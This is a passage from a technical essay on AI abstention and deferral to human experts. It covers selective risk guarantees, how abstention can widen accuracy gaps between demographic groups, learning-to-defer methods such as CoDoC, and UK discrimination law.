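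(1 + errors) / (1 + answers) ≤ target

so 19 errors in 199 answers would just satisfy a target of 10%. "Expected" means averaged over many repetitions of the whole procedure, and any single threshold may miss the target. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, applied the rule to 13,859 entries that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts, of which only 49% were correct. With a target of 10%, the average error rate among accepted entries was 9.6%, but the rate exceeded 10% in almost half of the random splits of the data.

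Both kinds of guarantee also depend on assumptions that are easy to break. The held-out cases must come from the same population as the later ones, and the usual formulas treat every case as independent. Entries from one receipt tend to be right or wrong together, and Gurram estimates that this cut the effective amount of evidence by about half. Several scans from one patient would raise the same problem. A developer can also invalidate the guarantee by using the same cases to fit the confidence score and choose the threshold. When Gurram did this with a flexible score, the error rate averaged 12.7% and exceeded the 10% target in 95% of splits. Requiring a high-probability guarantee that treats each receipt as one unit of evidence reduced coverage from 32% to 6%.

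### What the average can hide

Even a valid guarantee applies only to the cases as a whole. The following table shows what might happen in the 10,000-case example if the AI declines 1,750 cases.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 7,500 | 100 | 1,400 | 84.4% | 98.7% |
| Group B | 400 | 250 | 350 | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| All cases | 7,900 | 350 | 1,750 | 82.5% | 95.8% |

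Overall accuracy on the cases the AI answers rises from 92.5% to 95.8%, and the hospital could correctly certify an error rate below 5%. In group B, accuracy falls from 70% to 61.5%. The AI declined 350 B cases, of which it would have got 300 (86%) right. Its confidence in group B therefore tends to be lower on cases it would get right than on cases it would get wrong, but group A is so much larger that the overall curve still shows accuracy improving when the AI abstains.

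The certificate also depends on the mix of patients. If B's share of cases grew from 10% to 30%, while the AI's performance within each group stayed the same, the error rate among answered cases would rise from 4.2% to 10.5%. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of failure with small language models answering science questions, in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. When they changed the mix of easy and hard questions, the error rate under a single threshold exceeded the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials.

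### How abstention affected the worst group in five datasets

The figures for group B are invented, but real models behave in much the same way. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested abstention on five datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the correct answer. Three of them, Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, were also used to test group DRO. In a fourth, CivilComments, a model must classify online comments as toxic or not, and the cue is a mention of Christianity.

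In the fifth, CheXpert-device, the model must tell whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for tubes and other devices instead of fluid. It will then miss patients who have fluid but no device. A correct answer matters most for these patients, because doctors may not have diagnosed or treated them yet.

Jones and colleagues defined a group as each combination of correct answer and cue, such as blond men in CelebA. They trained ordinary networks, which never saw the group labels, and then raised the confidence threshold step by step. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. For the group that had the lowest accuracy before any abstention, the results were much worse:

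- On CelebA, accuracy fell as the network abstained more. The more confident it was about a member of this group, the more likely it was to be wrong.
- On Waterbirds, CivilComments and CheXpert-device, accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others, with little overall gain.
- On MultiNLI, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the network answered half of all cases. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95% over the same range.

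On MultiNLI, abstention removed more than three quarters of the next-worst group's error rate but less than a third of the worst group's. Every group's error rate fell, but the gap widened from 12 points to 20. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results to softmax response, so the choice between these two common scores doesn't explain the pattern.

#### The margin distribution

To explain these curves, Jones and colleagues gave each case a *margin*, which equals the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. Confident right answers lie far to the right of zero and confident errors lie far to the left. A threshold *τ* removes everything between −*τ* and *τ*, leaving the two tails. If *F*(*t*) is the share of cases with a margin of *t* or less, then

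selective accuracy(*τ*) = [1 − *F*(*τ*)] / [*F*(−*τ*) + 1 − *F*(*τ*)]

which is the right tail divided by both tails together.

Suppose the margins in one group follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The model is right on 84% of the group's cases when it answers everything. At a threshold of 1, it answers 50% of the cases correctly and 2.3% wrongly and abstains on the rest, so its accuracy on the cases it answers rises to 96%. If the mean is −0.2 instead, accuracy starts at 42%. At the same threshold, the model answers 11.5% of the cases correctly and 21.2% wrongly, so accuracy falls to 35%. Jones and colleagues prove that for any symmetric distribution that meets a mild condition on its shape, as the bell curve does, raising the threshold steadily increases accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and steadily reduces it for one that starts below.

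Group B starts at 70% accuracy, so symmetric margins could not produce the fall in the table. Margins with a long left tail could produce it, because the group would then have unusually many confident errors. The worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device had margins of this kind. Their accuracy started above 50%, then rose and later fell as the network abstained more.

#### The two reference classifiers

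A group can gain from abstention and still fall further behind, so Jones and colleagues needed a standard for a fair share of the benefit. Their *group-agnostic reference* gives as many right and wrong answers as the real selective classifier, but draws them at random, regardless of group, from the full model's right and wrong answers respectively.

In the 10,000-case example, the full model is right 9,250 times, 700 of them in B, and wrong 750 times, 300 of them in B. The threshold keeps 7,900 of the right answers and 350 of the wrong ones. If it kept the same share of right answers in every group, and the same share of wrong ones, B would have about 598 right and 140 wrong, an accuracy of 81%. With the threshold, B's accuracy is 61.5%.

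The *Robin Hood reference* favors the worst group more. It keeps right answers from the worst group first and wrong answers from the best group first. Group A has more than enough errors to account for all 350 wrong answers, so B could keep its 700 right answers and no wrong ones. Nobody could deploy either reference, because both require the correct answers in advance. A selective classifier that gave the worst group at least an even share of the benefit would fall between the two. On the worst groups, the real classifiers did substantially worse than even the group-agnostic reference.

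This is likely to be common, for a mathematical reason. A model abstains first on the cases it is least confident about. For the worst group to do as well as it would under the group-agnostic reference at every threshold, enough of those first cases must come from that group. How many is enough depends on the ratio of the groups' error rates. If the error rate is 30% in B and 5% in A, a case from B must be at least six times as likely as a case from A to be at the very bottom of the confidence ranking. This condition is harder to meet when the original gap is wider.

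#### Abstention after group-robust training

Jones and colleagues then repeated the experiments on networks trained with group DRO, which already had similar accuracy across groups. Abstention now raised the worst group's accuracy on every dataset, at about the rate of the group-agnostic reference, with small shortfalls on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Group DRO had moved the worst group's margins close to the other groups', so the worst group no longer had a cluster of confident errors that stayed above the threshold.

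Abstention works best on a model whose gaps between groups have already been repaired, which is a problem for a developer who wants to use it as a stopgap while training a better model. Group DRO also requires group labels in the training data, so a developer can't use it to protect a group without defining that group first.

The networks in these experiments are old, but newer models can have the same fault. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three models that classify photographs by matching them to text descriptions, and based confidence on the gap between the two best matches. On Waterbirds, the worst group's error rate was clearly above the group-agnostic reference in five of six tests. In one of them it was 28.1%, compared with 22.7% for the reference. On NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, they found no clear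 excess. The damage seems to depend on how strongly a misleading cue affects the model's confidence, which a developer would have to measure for each system.

Overall error is a poor way to detect unequal effects on demographic groups. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, found that abstention lowered the total error rate without making predictions more balanced between groups. In one comparison, methods that never abstained scored best on five of six fairness measures.

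### A guarantee for each group

A hospital that wants B's error rate below a limit has to set and test a threshold on B's cases. That requires labelled cases from B, and the system must be able to identify members of B when it decides whether to answer. The developer therefore needs the same information that it would need to exclude B.

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, the developer needs at least 29 answered cases without a mistake. If the guarantee has to hold for five groups at once, the usual correction divides the allowed 5% chance of failure by five, and the developer needs at least 44 such cases from each group. For 158 groups, the number in the intensive-care analysis described earlier, the minimum is 77 per group. The developer needs far more cases if the model makes even occasional errors, and declined cases do not count towards any of these totals.

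Salem and colleagues built a method that sets thresholds for a hierarchy of groups, from everyone down to narrow categories, and applies this correction. They tested it on 1,172 science questions with an error limit of 10%. The groups were difficulty levels estimated from each model's own confidence, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about groups of people, though it gives some idea of what is lost by using the method.

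| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, group thresholds | Trials over the limit, one threshold | Trials over the limit, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

For Qwen, the correction for testing several groups accounted for about 11 of the 37 points of lost coverage. Most of the rest came from setting each threshold on the cases it would handle. The narrow categories take the easy questions first, so the questions left for the broader thresholds are harder than average. These are small models, and a more accurate one would lose less coverage. On a more difficult set of questions, some of the models declined every question.

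Separate thresholds can increase coverage when the pooled error rate is so high that no single threshold can pass, because a developer may still be able to certify the groups on which the model does well. Gurram found this with Claude Sonnet 5's entries, grouped by how clearly each one matched text on the receipt. The advantage disappeared when two other models processed the same receipts. On easier documents, a single threshold gave more coverage.

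If no threshold passes for group B, the developer can decline all of B's cases, which in effect excludes B. It can instead apply a broader group's threshold to B, as Salem and colleagues do. Members of B then get answers, but the evidence for those answers comes partly from people outside B.

### Unequal coverage

A group can also lose out by getting fewer answers. In the table for the 10,000 cases, the AI answers 84% of A's cases and 65% of B's. Sahoo and colleagues prove that coverage is equal across groups at every threshold if and only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group. This follows because a group's coverage at a threshold is the share of its scores above that threshold, so two groups have equal coverage at every threshold exactly when their scores have the same distribution.

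A developer whose model is more accurate for one group than another can have confidence scores that are correct for each group or equal coverage at every threshold, but not both. If a score gives the true chance of being right, its average in each group equals the model's accuracy there, 95% for A and 70% for B. Two score distributions with different averages can't be identical, so coverage must differ at some threshold, though it might still be equal at the one the developer uses.

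Some of the inequality is avoidable, because a confidence score can also reflect things unrelated to whether the answer is right. On Waterbirds, confidence based on the gap between the two best matches partly reflected whether the bird suited its background. When the threshold was set so that the model answered 80% of cases overall, the rate for the least-answered group was 13 to 22 points lower. When Sahoo and colleagues used the strength of the best match alone, this shortfall shrank to 4 to 6 points, and the overall error rate rose by about 2 points. On NICO++, the same change narrowed the shortfall by at most 4 points and raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points.

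They also compared these results with the effect of mixing random noise into the confidence score. Adding noise always moves the score towards independence from group. A score made entirely of noise gives every group equal coverage on average but is useless for finding errors. A method that equalises coverage should therefore achieve a lower error rate than noise would at the same level of equality. Using the best match alone did so on Waterbirds, but not for one of the three models on NICO++.

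#### Abstention in a school mathematics system

Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Defer*, measured coverage for groups of real people. They used records from Eedi, an online mathematics platform, to predict whether a student would answer the next question correctly. Three kinds of model, each about 72% accurate, declined the 20% of predictions about which they were least certain. Accuracy on the rest rose by 2.3 to 3.0 points. The models declined different groups at these rates:

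| Group | Share of predictions declined |
|---|---|
| Female, male and unspecified gender | 19–22% |
| Quarters of students ranked by ability | 16–23% |
| School years 5 to 8 | 15–18% |
| School years 9 to 11 | 22–29% |

An audit by gender alone would have found almost no difference. Mitton and colleagues think the model declined more predictions for older students because they face harder mathematics, and they do not consider the difference unfair. They note that equal rates would require a separate threshold for each group.

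The models declined to predict least often for the weakest quarter of students, in 16–17% of cases. This may not benefit those students. The models were often highly confident that a student would fail a hard question, and Mitton and colleagues warn that confident predictions of failure could harm particular students. A low abstention rate helps a group only if the predictions it receives are good, and abstention rates alone can't show whether they are.

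### Making abstention more even

The simplest remedy is to choose how many cases the model declines in each group. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) describes a method that does this for yes-or-no decisions and also requires each group to receive the same share of positive decisions. A developer can set equal abstention rates or send more of a disadvantaged group's cases to humans. With enough abstentions, the method can meet the fairness requirement and still match the accuracy of an unconstrained classifier. This shifts the burden to the people whose cases are declined, and whether they are better off depends on who decides those cases.

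Another approach declines cases where the model's prediction looks unfair, as well as those where it looks uncertain. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a method that first searches for general patterns of discrimination in a model's predictions, and can then check whether the model treats people similar to the person in a given case differently. On data about reoffending in Wisconsin, the gaps in error rates between demographic groups shrank more when the method flagged every case that fitted a discriminatory pattern than when it flagged only those the individual check confirmed.

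Developers can also try to make sure that abstention never harms any group. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021), which deals with predictions of quantities rather than categories, calls this property *monotonic selective risk*, meaning that the error falls in every group as coverage falls. It proves that the property holds if people with the same model features have the same distribution of outcomes whichever group they belong to. The proof does not apply where the features relate to the outcome differently in the two groups, which is a common cause of the original failure.

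Small groups face a further problem, because a model has less evidence about them. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups, so abstention can widen existing disparities. To measure how little evidence there can be, O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, sorted 45,222 American census records into cells of people with identical recorded traits. Of the non-white people, 37% were in cells of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of the white people. They argue that a model using a confidence threshold declines cases from the smallest groups most often.

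Their own classifier abstains only when a statistical test rules out both possible answers. If 100 people have identical records and 50 of them have the outcome, there is enough evidence to show that giving everyone the same answer would be wrong half the time, so the classifier abstains. If only three people share a record and none has the outcome, the evidence is too weak to rule out either answer, so the classifier chooses the one that fits the broader groups they belong to.

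Small groups get more answers this way, but only by assuming that they resemble the larger groups around them. The main test also checked the classifier's answers against the same records used to produce them, so its high accuracy there is weak evidence of how accurate it would be for new people. O'Neill and Costello have only a preliminary procedure for combinations of traits absent from the data.

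None of these methods prevents deliberate misuse. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* warns of *strategic abstention*, in which an institution cites a model's uncertainty to avoid deciding on people it would prefer not to serve. A lender could choose a confidence score that tends to be low for applicants from one district, apply the same threshold to everyone and report high accuracy on the applications it decides. Its selective accuracy would look good even within that district. The low coverage there would reveal the practice if someone outside the lender could see the figure.

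## Handing cases to a human

Someone still has to decide the cases that a model declines. Under deferral, the model passes a case to a human to decide, so the choice to defer should depend on which of the two is more likely to be right. A confidence threshold depends only on the model, so it doesn't account for how likely the human is to be right.

### When to defer

For a case *x*, let *p*(*x*) be the chance that the model's answer is right and *q*(*x*) the chance that the human's answer is right. Let *c* be the cost of asking the human, on a scale where an error costs 1. The model's answer then costs 1 − *p*(*x*) on average, and the human's costs 1 − *q*(*x*) + *c*. Deferring is cheaper when

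*q*(*x*) − *c* > *p*(*x*)

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of the rule for errors that differ in seriousness, in which the system defers to a human when the model's expected loss exceeds the human's by at least a threshold *c*.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of reading a blurred chest X-ray correctly, and radiologists get 55% of such images right. The model should decide, even if the radiologist's time were free, because it is more likely to be right. On a sharp image of a patient with an unusual implant, the model might have a 93% chance and the radiologist a 99% chance. If *c* is 0.02, the hospital should defer, because 99% minus 2% is 97%, which is more than 93%. A rule that defers whenever the model's confidence is below 80% would make the wrong choice both times, sending the blurred image to the radiologist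 and leaving the sharp one to the model.

Chow's rule for abstention is the special case of deferral in which the human is equally accurate on every case. If an error counts as a loss of 1, the human is right 88% of the time, and asking them adds a loss of 0.03, then handing over a case has an expected loss of 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15, and the model should defer whenever its chance of being right is below 85%.

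In the 10,000-case example, the AI used a confidence threshold to decline 1,400 of group A's cases and 350 of group B's. The table shows what happens if humans decide those cases with their usual 88% accuracy.

| Who decides | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total | Cases for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for A, humans for B | 450 | 120 | 570 | 1,000 |
| AI when confident, humans otherwise | 268 | 292 | 560 | 1,750 |
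| AI when confident in A, humans otherwise and for all of B | 268 | 120 | 388 | 2,400 |

Deferring the AI's low-confidence cases to humans gives slightly fewer total errors than excluding B, but B still suffers 292 errors, compared with 300 if the AI decided every case. Humans prevent few errors on B because the AI would have got most of the B cases it defers right, and most of its errors on B are in the cases it keeps. Also sending all of B's cases to humans fixes this, but someone has to identify B's members, as in NHS skin cancer triage, where patients with darker skin get a second human read.

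The table also assumes that humans do as well on the declined cases as on the rest. The AI would have got 75% of A's declined cases right. If those cases are hard for everyone and humans also get 75% of them right, handing them to humans doesn't reduce the number of errors.

### Training a model to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed training the model with the human in mind, in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). The training data must include the human's answer to each case as well as the correct one. From these, the developer trains a classifier *h*, which predicts the answer, and a rejector *r*, which equals 1 if the case goes to the human and 0 if it doesn't. The aim is to minimise the average loss of the whole system:

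E[ (1 − *r*(*x*)) · 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} + *r*(*x*) · (1{*m* ≠ *y*} + *c*) ]

where *y* is the correct answer, *m* is the human's answer, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The classifier pays no penalty for errors on cases that go to the human, so it can specialise in the rest.

Madras and colleagues added to the loss a fairness term that penalises differences between groups in false positives and false negatives. In tests with three types of decision-maker, their method was more accurate at every deferral rate than a model trained to decline cases without information about who would take them, and it had a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness. However, in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) point out that the method needs information about each patient's group when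 in use.

#### A loss that a network can learn from

Neural networks learn by making small changes to their parameters that reduce the loss. A small change usually leaves every decision in the formula above unchanged, so the loss stays the same and doesn't show how to adjust the parameters. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes minimising such losses directly as computationally intractable for most kinds of model. Developers therefore train on a *surrogate*, a smooth loss whose minimum gives the same decisions.

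Mozannar and Sontag found the first surrogate for this problem with that guarantee, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). They treat "defer" as one more possible answer. A network that chooses among *K* diagnoses gets *K* + 1 outputs, which it converts into shares *π* that add up to 1. The loss on a case is

−log *π*(*y*) − 1{*m* = *y*} · log *π*(defer)

The first part rewards the network for giving a high share to the correct answer. The second rewards it for giving a high share to deferring, but only if the human was right.

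A short calculation shows why this works. Take cases that look alike to the network, and suppose that diagnosis *k* is correct in a proportion *η*(*k*) of them and that the human is right in a proportion *q*. The average loss is lowest when

*π*(*k*) = *η*(*k*) / (1 + *q*) and *π*(defer) = *q* / (1 + *q*)

The shares all have the same denominator, so "defer" gets the largest share exactly when *q* exceeds the chance that the best diagnosis is right. This is the deferral rule with *c* set to zero. If two diagnoses have chances of 60% and 40% and the human is right 80% of the time, the shares are 0.33 and 0.22 for the diagnoses and 0.44 for "defer", so the network defers. If the human is right 55% of the time, the shares are 0.39, 0.26 and 0.35, so the network answers.

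The guarantee assumes a network flexible enough to represent any function. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar et al., 2023) later showed that with more limited models, training on this surrogate may not find a version of the model and rejector that makes no errors, even when one exists. Small groups face a more basic difficulty, because the network has to learn both its own accuracy and the human's on B's cases, and both estimates depend on the few B cases in the training data.

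#### Adding deferral to a finished model

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually can't retrain it, but it can train a separate rejector on the model's outputs, the clinicians' answers and the correct answers for past cases. Soen and colleagues note that this takes far fewer resources than retraining a large model, but that simple rules based on the model's scores can fail when the experts are specialised or the population changes.

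Learned rejectors also have trouble with specialists. In *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026) found that systems that choose among several experts tend to favour whichever expert is best on most cases. For example, a dermatologist with long experience of dark skin might be the best choice for 5% of patients, but a system trained in the usual way might almost never choose her. Cortes and colleagues designed a loss that corrects for this imbalance, and it improved results on image classification and on choosing between language models, though all of their experts were AI models.

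### CoDoC and the breast-screening results

The best-known medical system of this kind is CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023) describes it as a wrapper around a diagnostic AI that nobody can modify.

CoDoC receives one number for each image, the diagnostic AI's confidence score. It learns how to use this score from past cases that include the score, the clinicians' opinion, and the true diagnosis as established by a biopsy or laboratory test. From these cases it estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, and it defers to the clinicians in the score ranges where they are more accurate.

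The British breast screening training set had 12,169 cases but only 243 cancers. With so few cancers, many different cutoffs perform equally well on the training set but differently on new patients. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, which leaves one best set of cutoffs.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the mammograms of 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC deferred to that process, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the process alone, missed no more cancers, and reduced clinicians' work by 66%. At a different setting, it detected 71.0% of cancers, compared with 67.6% for the human readers. Its specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) was 95.1%, compared with 96.1% for the readers. The researchers counted this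 as no worse because it was within their five-point margin, but it means about a quarter more false alarms.

CoDoC was also tested with five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, using data from Bangladesh. For three of the systems, it cut false positives by 5–15% at the same sensitivity. For the other two, no rule based on the confidence score could have produced a significant improvement. A confidence score may not contain the information needed to tell when a clinician would do better.

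That limit matters for badly served groups, because CoDoC treats two patients with the same score alike. Suppose the cases with a given score have the same mix of groups, and the same accuracy for each group, as the 10,000-case example. The AI would be more accurate than the humans on average, so CoDoC would leave all of these cases to the AI, including the group B cases that humans would decide better.

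The results also came from past records. The clinicians had made their decisions years earlier, under normal conditions, and did not know that an AI would later pick out some of their cases. Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as hypothetical.

Sweden's MASAI trial, a later randomised trial of about 106,000 women reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, tested a more cautious design. An AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Compared with standard double reading, the AI-supported process found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. This supports using AI to decide where to direct radiologists' attention, but the trial did not test letting the AI clear women on its own, which accounts for most of CoDoC's reduction in clinicians' workload.

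### How people decide the cases they receive

Every calculation so far assumes that the human's accuracy on a case depends only on that case. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested whether it also depends on which other cases the system sends to the human.

The researchers first examined which cases three standard methods defer to a human. One method uses only the model's confidence, one compares that confidence with an estimate of the human's, and one trains the model together with the rejector, which decides what to defer. On a set of chest X-rays in which only 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs when they deferred about 10% of all X-rays. The researchers then made one class rare in the training data of three other datasets, and in each, that class took up a larger share of the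 deferred cases. On a collection of tweets, for instance, the share rose from about half to about 90%.

These minorities are diagnoses and categories, not groups of people, and sending rare conditions to a human may be right, but the human then sees a very unusual mix of cases. To measure the effect of such a mix, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 online participants to classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. One group received equal numbers of each, another received 90% smooth galaxies, and a third received 10%. All the pictures came from the same two pools.

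Accuracy on each kind of galaxy clearly depended on the mix, and participants did worse on whichever kind they saw most. They classified 62% of smooth galaxies correctly when nearly all the pictures were smooth, 72% when the mix was even, and 79% when smooth galaxies were rare. Average accuracy over all pictures was about 75% with the even mix and 65% with either uneven mix, but the overall difference between conditions was not statistically significant in the researchers' model.

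Participants made more errors on the common galaxies, which is surprising because airport screeners and radiologists tend to miss rare things. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants began to doubt themselves after a run of identical answers, like students who have answered "C" five times in a row. In the lopsided conditions, people who broke a long run of identical answers were more likely to be wrong than people who broke a short one.

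The participants were not experts, were not told what mix of cases to expect, and got no feedback, so the effect could be quite a bit larger or smaller in a hospital. Telling clinicians that the deferred cases are mostly of one kind might remove part of it. But a developer who measures radiologists' performance on an ordinary day's X-rays and uses that figure in the deferral rule is assuming that they will do equally well on deferred cases that are mostly suspected collapsed lungs.

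Human decisions can also be biased against the group that deferral is meant to protect. *Unequal Uncertainty* cites work by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang on people who could override an algorithm's recommendation. Most of the overrides were no better than random or favoured people who were already better off. A small minority of decision-makers outperformed the algorithm on both accuracy and equity, but nobody can reliably identify them in advance. In the 10,000-case example, humans were equally accurate for A and B. If they were right in only 68% of B's cases, the AI would be slightly more accurate at 70%, and excluding B from the AI would not help its members.

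### Tired experts and long queues

Even an unbiased expert isn't equally reliable all day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They built a rejector that uses the time and the expert's recent record to defer less as the expert tires.

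To test it on chest X-rays, they simulated a radiologist whose accuracy declined over each day. The new rejector raised the system's average AUC, a measure of how well it ranks sick patients above healthy ones, from 0.792 to about 0.837. They exaggerated the decline to make differences between methods easier to see, so a real hospital should expect a smaller gain. A more realistic test used the recorded answers of three people who had labelled everyday photographs. Accuracy improved by 3.8 and 1.8 points for two of them, and by 0.8 points for the third, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

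Deferring less in the late morning makes sense only if the AI is more accurate than the tired human. For group B, a tired human who is 78% accurate would still do better than the AI, which is 70% accurate. A system that uses only the AI's overall accuracy of 92.5% would give those cases to the AI. Mou and colleagues raise two other concerns. The system estimates the expert's performance only from the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring, it can't detect when the expert recovers. An employer could also use the records to monitor staff.

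Limited staff create a similar pressure. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out how the deferral rule should change as a queue builds up. Let *h* be the model's chance of being right, *e* the cost of a wrong answer, and *M* the full cost of one more deferral, including the extra waiting it causes for later cases. The best policy defers when

*e*(1 − *h*) > *M*, that is, when *h* < 1 − *M*/*e*

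With *e* = 1 and an empty queue, *M* might be 0.1, and the system would defer whenever the model's chance of being right is below 90%. If a long queue raises *M* to 0.35, the cutoff drops to 65%, and the AI, which is 70% accurate on B's cases, decides them again. The policy minimizes total cost, but a group that depends on human review loses it on busy days. A hospital that wants to keep human review for B has to reserve staff for B or let those patients wait. If staff can review only 600 of B's 1,000 cases and the AI decides the rest, B's errors rise from 120 to 192.

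A system that defers cases to humans learns whether the model was right only when a human reviews the case. If a lucky run makes the model seem more accurate than it is, the system stops deferring and never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. To avoid this, the algorithm by Saketos and colleagues uses a low estimate of the model's accuracy until it has enough reviews, so it defers more at first. If it were applied separately to each group, it would send more of a small group's cases to humans, because evidence about small groups accumulates slowly. The version they tested tracks levels of confidence, not groups, and assumes that the experts are always right.

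### Deferral that takes account of groups

Zhang and colleagues designed PecMan, a medical imaging system that aims to perform equally well across groups without asking for a patient's group at the time of use. The developer needs group labels for training, to fit one model per group, each with its own final layer on top of a shared network. For each image, another network, the gate, selects one or more of these models, a clinician, or both. A further network combines their answers.

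PecMan was compared with eight other methods on skin, breast and chest images, with groups defined by sex, age or race. The main measure was AUC with a deduction for differences between groups, averaged over different amounts of clinician involvement. PecMan scored highest on all four datasets. On the chest X-rays grouped by race, it scored 92.2, compared with 91.0 for the next best method and 90.8 for a version of Madras and colleagues' approach with the fairness term.

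The gate did not need to identify groups very accurately. On the skin images, when half the cases went to the AI models, about 35% of all cases went to the model for the right sex and 15% to the model for the wrong one. Each model worked reasonably well on the other sex, so these errors did limited harm. They would do more harm if one group's model performed poorly on the other group's images.

Zhang and colleagues used simulated clinicians in these tests, making them about three points more accurate than the basic AI and scattering their errors at random. On three of the four datasets, the clinicians were equally accurate for every group. The tests therefore had a reliable human fallback built in and can't show whether one exists in practice. According to Zhang and colleagues' analysis, if the gate always chose the best available decision-maker for each image, any remaining gap between groups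 would equal the difference in how good that best option is. Better routing therefore can't close the gap when both the AI and the doctors do badly on a group.

### Showing the prediction with a warning

When a model defers or abstains, the person deciding the case does not see its answer. *Unequal Uncertainty* compares this with *selective friction*, in which the person always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if the model is uncertain. In the designs it considers, a human makes the final decision in every case, and only the help that person receives differs.

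It objects to withholding uncertain predictions because under-represented groups get more of them. A loan applicant from such a group would more often have their case decided by a loan officer without AI help, with longer delays and less consistent decisions, while a similar applicant from a larger group would get an AI-assisted decision. Withholding also discards information, since an uncertain prediction may still be better than none.

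Friction keeps the model's prediction available, but people may misuse it. Pesenti and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which seeing the model's prediction pulled people's judgements towards it. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, write that clinicians often rely too much or too little on AI second opinions. The worst outcome in *Unequal Uncertainty* occurs when the model gives a favourable but uncertain prediction, such as a low risk of default, and the lender treats the uncertainty warning as a reason to refuse the loan. If lenders do this more often to some groups, the warning harms the people it was meant to help.

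In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as the scores came with written warnings about the tool's limits. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that such warnings are unlikely to make judges much more sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate the tool and the score still anchors their decision. The paper argues that friction is legally preferable but leaves open whether it leads to better decisions.

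#### The discrimination argument

The legal case rests on Britain's Equality Act 2010, which separates direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and the law allows almost no justification for it. *Unequal Uncertainty* concludes that using an uncertainty threshold probably isn't direct discrimination, though the point is unsettled. Uncertainty depends on data quality, sample size and the model's fit, so it isn't tied closely enough to any one characteristic.

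Indirect discrimination is the more likely claim. A court would ask whether the institution applies a neutral rule to everyone, whether the rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and whether it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Withholding predictions above a fixed level of uncertainty is a neutral rule, and the slower, less consistent human process could count as the disadvantage. Reducing errors is a legitimate aim, but the institution would have to show that withholding predictions does reduce them and that no less discriminatory alternative would work. *Unequal Uncertainty* names three alternatives: correcting the model's confidence scores, setting thresholds by group, and friction.

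Friction is easier to defend because everyone goes through the same process and nobody loses the prediction. It could still be unlawful if evidence from a particular lender or court showed that the flags led to biased overrides. Thresholds set by group and a rule that sends every member of group B to a human are both open to challenge because they use the protected characteristic directly. If a court decided that the human process was the less favourable one, the institution could face a claim of direct discrimination, and it would be no defence that the AI makes more errors on B.

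Public bodies, unlike private lenders, must also look for such problems before they arise. In the *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken the law by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased, although nobody had proved that it was.

British data protection law, by contrast, gives organisations a reason to involve a human. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets them make most decisions by computer alone if they provide safeguards, such as a right to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Those safeguards are not required if a human has "meaningful" involvement, a term the Act leaves ministers to define. A lender can therefore avoid them by adding a reviewer who approves almost everything. If that reviewer's few overrides go against one group, the lender is also more likely to face a claim of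 indirect discrimination.

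## The ethical case for excluding a group, and the objections

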